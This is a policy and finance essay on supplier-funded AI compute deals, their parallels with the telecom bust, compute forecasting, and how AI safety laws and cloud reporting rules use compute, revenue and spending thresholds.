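Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion in 2001 and 2002 for bad debts and customer loans, but lost sales did far more damage. Its revenue fell to about $12 billion in 2002, roughly $22 billion a year less than at the peak. Nortel's revenue fell to about $11 billion, and its $27 billion loss in 2001 came mostly from writing down companies it had bought with its own overpriced shares. An investor who had looked only at the loans would have missed most of the risk, and one who looks only at Nvidia's stakes and guarantees today would probably miss most of it too.

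The loans also made the earlier sales look better than they were. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless internet company that went bankrupt in April 2001. A US court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, to raise Lucent's sales. The court ordered Lucent to return a $188 million payment. Nobody has shown that Nvidia has done anything like this, and it would have no reason to during a shortage.

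Most of the other differences favour Nvidia. Lucent was short of cash when it made its promises, while Nvidia generated $69.9 billion of free cash flow in half a year. Winstar and similar companies had few users, but Anthropic and OpenAI have large and growing revenue. Most of the fibre that telecoms companies laid was still unused years later, whereas owners of AI chips could rent them out at rising prices in 2026. Nvidia also buys shares more often than it makes loans. A struggling customer doesn't have to repay shareholders, so Nvidia's money is less likely to push it into bankruptcy.

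The AI boom compares unfavourably with the telecom boom in two ways. Shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, so Nvidia would probably recover less from a failed customer than Lucent did as a lender. Unused fibre also kept most of its usefulness for decades, which let later companies buy it cheaply and build on it, whereas a chip that sits idle for four years loses most of its value.

The telecoms case also shows why this kind of trouble is hard to spot early. Lucent's customers grew quickly until they could no longer raise money, and then much of the demand disappeared within about a year.

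### Markets in late 2026

Tangermann (2026), in *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation*, reported at the start of November 2026 that investors had been watching the circular deals with growing fear. Two weeks later Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, declared the old AI gold rush over. Both articles describe investors' mood, which can change quickly, so prices are better evidence.

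Prices gave mixed evidence of a bubble. Francis noted that by November 10 investors were discussing a value of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic's listing, down from $2 trillion a month earlier. OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion, less than it had sought. Investors had lowered their expectations, but both figures were still well above the previous valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI. When Anthropic's shares began trading, they opened 34% above the offer price. Investors who expected a bubble to burst soon would hardly have paid that much more, although investors also bid up shares on the first day of trading in 1999.

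In the same weeks, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, less than two weeks later, and said the return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

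The episode shows very little about how much the laboratories and neoclouds depended on Nvidia's money. Huang has been the main public defender of Nvidia's investments in its customers, and a new chief executive might have cut them, so the laboratories' and neoclouds' shares should have fallen if investors expected the funding to stop. But the episode was over within two weeks, Anthropic's listing and Nvidia's quarterly results came out in the same month, and the reports raised separate worries about security and export controls. The episode does show that much of the industry's funding depends on decisions at one company, and those decisions could change for reasons unrelated to demand for AI.

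### What this means for forecasts

People who forecast AI progress usually need to know how much compute exists and how fast it will grow. Which data are best depends on the question.

| Question | What to use | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing exists now? | Chips delivered, checked against the power of working data centres | Too high, because some chips are waiting for installation |
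| How much are users willing to pay for? | Laboratories' revenue, minus sales to their own suppliers | Too high if they sell below cost |
| Is computing scarce? | Short-term rental prices | Too high, because suppliers fund some of the bidders |
| How much will arrive in two or three years? | Sites under construction and take-or-pay minimums | Too high if funding stops |

Announced capacity is useful for forecasting only after a discount. Suppose a laboratory has announced ten gigawatts, of which two are under construction, three are under take-or-pay contracts, and five are in a letter of intent. A forecaster might expect 90% of the capacity under construction to open. For the contracted sites, 67% is reasonable, since developers abandoned a third of the planned projects in the Fed staff's data. For the letter of intent, 30% matches the share of Nvidia's $100 billion plan for OpenAI that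 went ahead, though one case is very weak evidence for a rate. The expected total is then 1.8 + 2.0 + 1.5, or 5.3 gigawatts.

The average of 5.3 gigawatts hides the most important uncertainty, which is whether funding will continue. If funding stopped, the letter of intent would probably come to nothing and perhaps half of the contracted sites would never open, leaving about three gigawatts. If funding continued, the laboratory might get eight. An outcome near the average is unlikely because the projects tend to succeed or fail together, so it is better to forecast the two cases separately, with a probability for each.

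#### How much a funding stop would slow computing

Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold each year. At that pace, the total would be 66 million at the end of 2026 and 218 million at the end of 2027. The table shows what would happen if funding stopped at the start of 2027 and growth resumed at its earlier rate in 2028.

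| Chips added in 2027 | Stock at the end of 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Delay compared with no stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 million (no stop) | 218 million | 3.3 times | None |
| 20% fewer | 187 million | 2.8 times | 1.5 months |
| Half as many | 142 million | 2.1 times | 4 months |
| As many as in 2026 | 112 million | 1.7 times | 7 months |
| None | 66 million | None | 12 months |

The 20% case assumes that demand equal to the highest estimate of Nvidia's self-funded revenue disappears and nobody else buys the chips. That would delay the growth of computing by only about six weeks, because the stock of computing power more than triples each year and would quickly make up the loss. The larger delays would happen only if lenders and independent investors also pulled back. A long bust would do much more harm than the table suggests, since growth might not return to its old rate for years, as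 happened with telecoms spending after 2001.

The effect on AI progress depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Matsuoka assumes that the compute used in a frontier training run grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run ten times larger than today's would come in about two and a half years. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, it would take almost six.

Progress would probably slow by less than that, because laboratories also find ways to get more from the same computing. If better methods tripled effective computing each year on top of hardware growth, a hundredfold gain would take 2.3 years with fast hardware growth and 3.1 years with slow growth, a delay of about nine months. But researchers need computing to test new methods, so a shortage of money would probably slow those improvements too.

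A bust would also make computing cheaper. Installed chips would keep running as long as somebody could pay for their electricity, and bankrupt owners' creditors would rent them out for whatever they could get. A laboratory with plenty of cash, or one owned by a profitable company such as Google, might train larger models in the first year of a bust than it could have afforded during the boom. A forecaster who inferred a fall in computing from the fall in spending would then be badly wrong, at least until the existing chips wore out.

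## Laws and rules that depend on spending or compute

A misleading measure is harder to replace in a statute than in a forecast. Under the main AI laws, whether a developer must follow safety rules depends on the amount of computation used in training, and often on the developer's revenue too. Some bills have used the cost of training or total spending on AI. Competition authorities consider who controls a laboratory. Circular deals don't change a count of operations, but they can change any figure in dollars, and they give suppliers influence that tests of control often don't capture.

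### Thresholds in late 2026

| Law or bill | Computation used in training | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force for these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
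| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10²⁶ | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Bill in House committees |
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |

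The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of California's (DLA Piper, 2025). Regulators presume that a general-purpose model whose total training computation exceeds it has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a laboratory with no revenue is therefore €15 million, however much its suppliers have invested in it.

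SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every developer above the threshold must report serious safety incidents and publish a short report when it releases a model. Only a "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. California State Assembly staff described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047.

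New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the cost test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois adopted the same revenue figure in July 2026, though many of the duties in its law begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

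The main new trigger of 2026 is in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would add up a developer's spending on AI over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending would fall into a second tier, which would bring assessments by independent, government-licensed organisations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on July 23. In June the same two representatives circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed both proposals, spending would replace yearly revenue as the main financial test in the United States.

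A federal executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models but left the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains.

### Whose price counts

Suppose a training run takes 40 million GPU-hours, and each chip sustains 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run uses about 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above every computation threshold in the table. It costs $120 million at $3 per GPU-hour and $80 million at $2, so a $100 million cost threshold covers the run only if the price is above $2.50.

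Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill would have required developers to value their computing at the "average market prices of cloud compute" when training began. Developers could make a reasonable estimate themselves. Using market prices solves most of the problems that circular deals cause, because a laboratory that paid with cloud credits, received warrants or trained on its own chips would have used the same price as one that paid cash. New York's original bill took a similar approach, and *RTFB*, a commentary on it, called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

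The rule did not make clear which market price to use, which gave developers latitude. At an assumed list price of $4 per GPU-hour, the example run costs $160 million. With the 56% discount that Google publicly offered for three-year commitments, it costs about $70 million. Both are public market prices, and a developer could reasonably have chosen either. Market prices also change over time. If the price rose by 30%, from $2 to $2.60 per GPU-hour, the cost of the run would rise from $80 million to $104 million, so two laboratories could train identical models a few months apart and only the later one would be covered.

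Suppliers fund some of the companies that bid for scarce chips, which can also raise the average price and make training runs by laboratories without supplier backing cross the threshold sooner. This effect is probably small compared with the effect of letting developers choose a price.

SB 1047 would also have based its fines on cost. For the most serious violations, the maximum fine would have been 10% of the market value of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for repeat violations. Because the maximum depended on market value, a discount from a friendly supplier would not have reduced it. For the example run at $3 an hour, the maximum would have been $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for later ones.

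#### Amounts "paid or incurred"

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines AI development spending as "amounts paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, rather than by market prices. A laboratory can't change its total by choosing whether to expense the money at once or spread it over several years.

But the definition has no rule for counting a supplier's help. Suppose a cloud company gives a new laboratory $800 million of cloud credits in return for shares, and the laboratory uses them all and spends $300 million of its own cash. If the credits count at face value, the laboratory has spent $1.1 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold. If they count at what the same computing would cost elsewhere, say $500 million, the total is $800 million. If they don't count, it is $300 million. Counting the credits makes more sense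 than ignoring them, because the laboratory gave up shares for them, but the bill should specify which price to use.

A smaller question is whether to subtract the value of warrants from a laboratory's spending. A laboratory that pays $1.1 billion for chips and receives warrants worth 15% of that has a net cost of $935 million. The phrase "amounts paid" suggests $1.1 billion, though a lawyer could argue for $935 million.

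The bill is even less clear for a company that owns its chips. The 100,000 chips in the earlier 90-day example cost $3.6 billion to buy, while renting them for the run would cost $432 million. The bill counts amounts "attributable" to AI development, so the owner could argue that only the part of the purchase price covering those 90 days counts, which would put its spending well below $1 billion. A regulator could reply that the company bought the chips to develop AI and should count their full price. Commitments to buy computing in future years probably don't count under either reading, because a company usually doesn't incur the cost until it receives the computing.

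### What a FLOP test misses

These arguments don't arise when a law counts operations, because the total is the same however the developer paid. The developer also knows how fast the chips are and how long it used them, so its count should be much more accurate than an outsider's estimate.

The main weakness is that the count mostly covers only training. The half of OpenAI's computing that served users at the end of 2025, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 40 hours if each sustained 8 × 10¹⁴ a second. Such computing can make a model more useful, because a model often gives a better answer when it spends longer on a question, and a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once. Neither the EU nor the states count it toward the threshold, except where the Commission's guidelines include computing used to generate training data.

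Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The original bill for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covered some distilled models, but the amended definition doesn't mention them. A distilled model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could be nearly as capable as the model it imitates and still fall below every threshold in the table.

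Better training methods gradually make a compute threshold outdated, because the same number of operations yields a stronger model each year. This is a reason to lower the threshold. At the same time, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which is a reason to raise the threshold to avoid burdening companies far behind the frontier. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, even though it tells officials to consider gains in efficiency. Letting them do both would be better.

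California's approach is more flexible because its Department of Technology must recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A FLOP count makes it easy for developers to tell in advance but hard for outsiders to check, unless cloud companies also report.

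### Revenue and spending

Lawmakers like revenue tests because auditors check revenue and because the tests exempt small companies that can't afford lawyers. But a young laboratory can have little revenue and a lot of compute if investors or suppliers pay for it. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product to sell but had reportedly raised about $3 billion. Its investors included Alphabet and Nvidia. A third of that money would buy 500 million GPU-hours at $2 each, enough for twelve runs like the example.

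If a laboratory like this trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. It would have to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or have to tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. If it never released the model, it wouldn't have to publish a report on it either.

The table compares four invented developers, assuming that each releases its model in Europe and the United States.

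| Developer | Training FLOP | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | EU presumption | SB 53's heaviest duties | FRONTIER Act's "large" tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laboratory funded by suppliers | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | $3 billion | Yes | No | No |
| Laboratory with its first customers | 3 × 10²⁶ | $30 million | $3 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Profitable software company | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $5 billion | $400 million | Yes | Yes | No |
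| Laboratory with very efficient methods | 5 × 10²⁵ | $1 billion | $2 billion | Yes | No | No |

The bill's spending test covers a laboratory with its first customers, which SB 53 largely exempts. It misses a new laboratory that has no revenue, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. Requiring only spending would fix this, and it would be hard to argue that a company that has spent $3 billion on AI can't afford to write a safety framework.

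SB 53 does not define "gross revenues," so a laboratory near the law's revenue threshold may fall on either side of it depending on whether it counts its cloud partners' cut of sales as its own revenue. With $600 million of sales through these partners and a 20% cut, it would report either $600 million or $480 million. Purchases by the laboratory's own suppliers count in full under either method, so they could push it over the threshold, though a supplier has little reason to want that.

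Revenue thresholds also lag behind a laboratory's growth. A laboratory that earned $100 million in 2026 and earns $5 billion in 2027 would become a large developer only at the start of 2028. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this delay by recalculating the totals each month, though its three-year window smooths out a sudden rise.

### Who controls a laboratory

SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the revenue of a developer's affiliates together with its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. This helps the laws cover developers like xAI, which had little revenue of its own in 2024. Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, whose revenue was far above the $500 million threshold. If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the two companies' revenue would probably have counted together.

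Suppliers rarely count as affiliates because they hold minority stakes, such as Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI. A laboratory with no sales could pay for all its computing with money from Google and Nvidia and still count as a small company under the law. The FRONTIER Act's definition is even narrower, probably because of a drafting mistake. Read literally, it covers only control "through an intermediary", so a company that controlled a laboratory directly might not be an affiliate.

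UK law lets the Competition and Markets Authority review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, which requires much less than a majority of the votes. It considered three of the main partnerships and didn't open an in-depth investigation into any of them.

In September 2024, the CMA decided that it couldn't review Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Anthropic's UK revenue was below the £70 million that the law then required, and the two companies didn't meet the alternative test of a 25% share of supply. Two months later, the CMA found that Google hadn't acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but that this hadn't grown into control, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing. The CMA added that its decision was about jurisdiction and didn't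 mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

The Amazon decision depended on Anthropic's low sales in Britain, not on how much computing it was buying, because the test was a revenue threshold much like SB 53's. The Microsoft decision was more thorough, but a control test still applies to one investor at a time. If three cloud companies each own 10% of a laboratory and together supply nearly all of its computing, none of them controls it, although the laboratory could hardly operate without them. Merger law exists to protect competition, so the CMA's decisions don't show whether these partnerships are safe in other ways.

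### Cloud companies as checkpoints

Because laboratories rent most of their computing, a regulator could ask cloud companies to report large training runs or even stop them. Under SB 1047, when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster would have had to identify the customer, record its "means and source of payment", assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead place their duties on developers.

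Measurement is a strong reason to use cloud companies as a regulatory checkpoint. A cloud company has to count chip-hours to bill its customers, so a regulator can check a developer's own figure against the company's records. There are also far fewer cloud companies with large clusters than potential developers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have a conflict of interest because they own shares in the laboratories they would be checking. If shutting down one of Anthropic's training runs cut the value of Amazon's $238.7 billion stake by just 1%, Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion. SB 1047 capped a cluster operator's penalty at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million for a series of related ones. The fine alone would not persuade a company to accept a loss that large, although a regulator or court could also order it to comply.

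Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it some reason to be careful, since it would lose a great deal if one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster. The stake also gives it better information than an ordinary supplier has. But Amazon would bear only part of the harm from a disaster and the whole cost of refusing Anthropic's business.

The checkpoint also has gaps that have nothing to do with ownership:

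- A laboratory could split the 40-million-hour run equally among three clouds. Each would see about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below 10²⁶, and only a regulator who added up the reports would find the whole run.
- SB 1047 defined a cluster as one that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit speed. The same run on 10,000 chips would take 167 days but would fall outside the definition. A Senate bill in the previous Congress used the same figure to define a "covered data center", according to the U.S. Congress text.
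- Google and Meta train models in their own data centres and have no outside supplier to report them.

It makes sense for cloud companies to report chip-hours, customers and their own stake in each customer, and for someone without a stake to decide whether a model is safe. The FRONTIER Act already requires this independence of auditors, since a large developer could not hire one if either had a financial interest in the other. The same rule can't sensibly apply to cloud companies that report chip-hours, because it would disqualify most of the firms that can see the training runs.

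### Proposed remedies

#### Disclosure of supplier-funded purchases

US accounting rules already require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue. Regulators could also require a supplier to publish its total direct and indirect sales to companies whose shares it owns or whose debts it guarantees. Investors could then calculate the share of sales that the supplier funded over several years. Gomes (2026), a finance professor, argues in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that the Federal Reserve needs much better data on private lenders, on the links between borrowers and intermediaries, and on who would ultimately bear the losses, and that raising interest rates is no substitute for that knowledge.

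Suppliers would object that the figure could reveal confidential prices. This concern is partly valid, because if the total covered only two or three laboratories, each could infer a good deal about the others. Publishing the total once a year and giving regulators the breakdown would reduce the problem. It would be harder to stop companies from restructuring their deals to avoid the definition, for example by investing through a fund, so a disclosure rule should cover guarantees and special-purpose companies from the start.

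From January 2027, New York will require large AI developers to disclose some of their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft but not Nvidia, which owns about 3.5%. Anthropic probably has nobody to name because it went public in November 2026, even though Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, covers only ownership, so a supplier that guaranteed a laboratory's leases without buying shares wouldn't appear either.

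The Financial Accounting Standards Board's 2025 update to its rules on warrants should make suppliers' sales easier to compare, but it doesn't require anyone to report how much of those sales the supplier funded. The position US securities regulators took on network swaps in 2002 doesn't help much either, because most AI deals deliver chips that customers use.

#### A standard price for computing

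A government agency could publish an average price per GPU-hour every few months for each main type of chip. Developers would use it to value credits, discounted computing and their own chips. This would keep the best feature of SB 1047 but stop developers from picking a convenient price. At an official price of $2.60, every developer would value the 40-million-hour run at $104 million.

Collecting the prices needed to set a standard price for compute would be difficult, because the largest contracts are confidential and include shares or guarantees. An average of published prices would be too high, and an average of contract prices would contain the same hidden discounts that the standard price is meant to remove. A law that only needs to identify large training runs can avoid these problems by counting FLOP. A standard price is more useful for spending tests, fines and comparisons between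 companies' accounts, which need a figure in dollars.

#### Limits on banks' exposure

Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting borrowing in AI and private credit, partly through capital requirements and concentration limits on banks. A capital requirement makes a bank fund more of each loan with its shareholders' money, so the shareholders absorb more of the loss if the borrower fails. A concentration limit caps how much a bank can lend to one borrower or sector.

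In the IMF's severe stress-test scenario, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below their required capital, up from 18% a year earlier. The test covers many risks besides AI, so it doesn't show how much AI lending contributes.

A lending limit applied to each borrower separately would miss much of the risk. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of core capital lends $10 billion each to a cloud company, a data-centre developer and a neocloud. International rules generally cap lending to one borrower or connected group at 25% of a bank's core capital, and each loan is well within that limit at 10%. If all three borrowers depend on rent from the same AI laboratory, 30% of the bank's capital is at risk on one customer. The rules already require banks to group borrowers that depend on each other, but a bank can do that only if it knows who pays the rent.

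Tighter limits would make data centres more expensive to finance, including those with plenty of independent customers. They could also push lending towards insurers and private funds, which bank regulators don't supervise, though higher capital requirements for loans to those funds would close part of that gap. Limits would make a bust less damaging, but they wouldn't make AI spending easier to measure. Banks would apply them better if suppliers first had to disclose which customers they fund and whose leases they guarantee.
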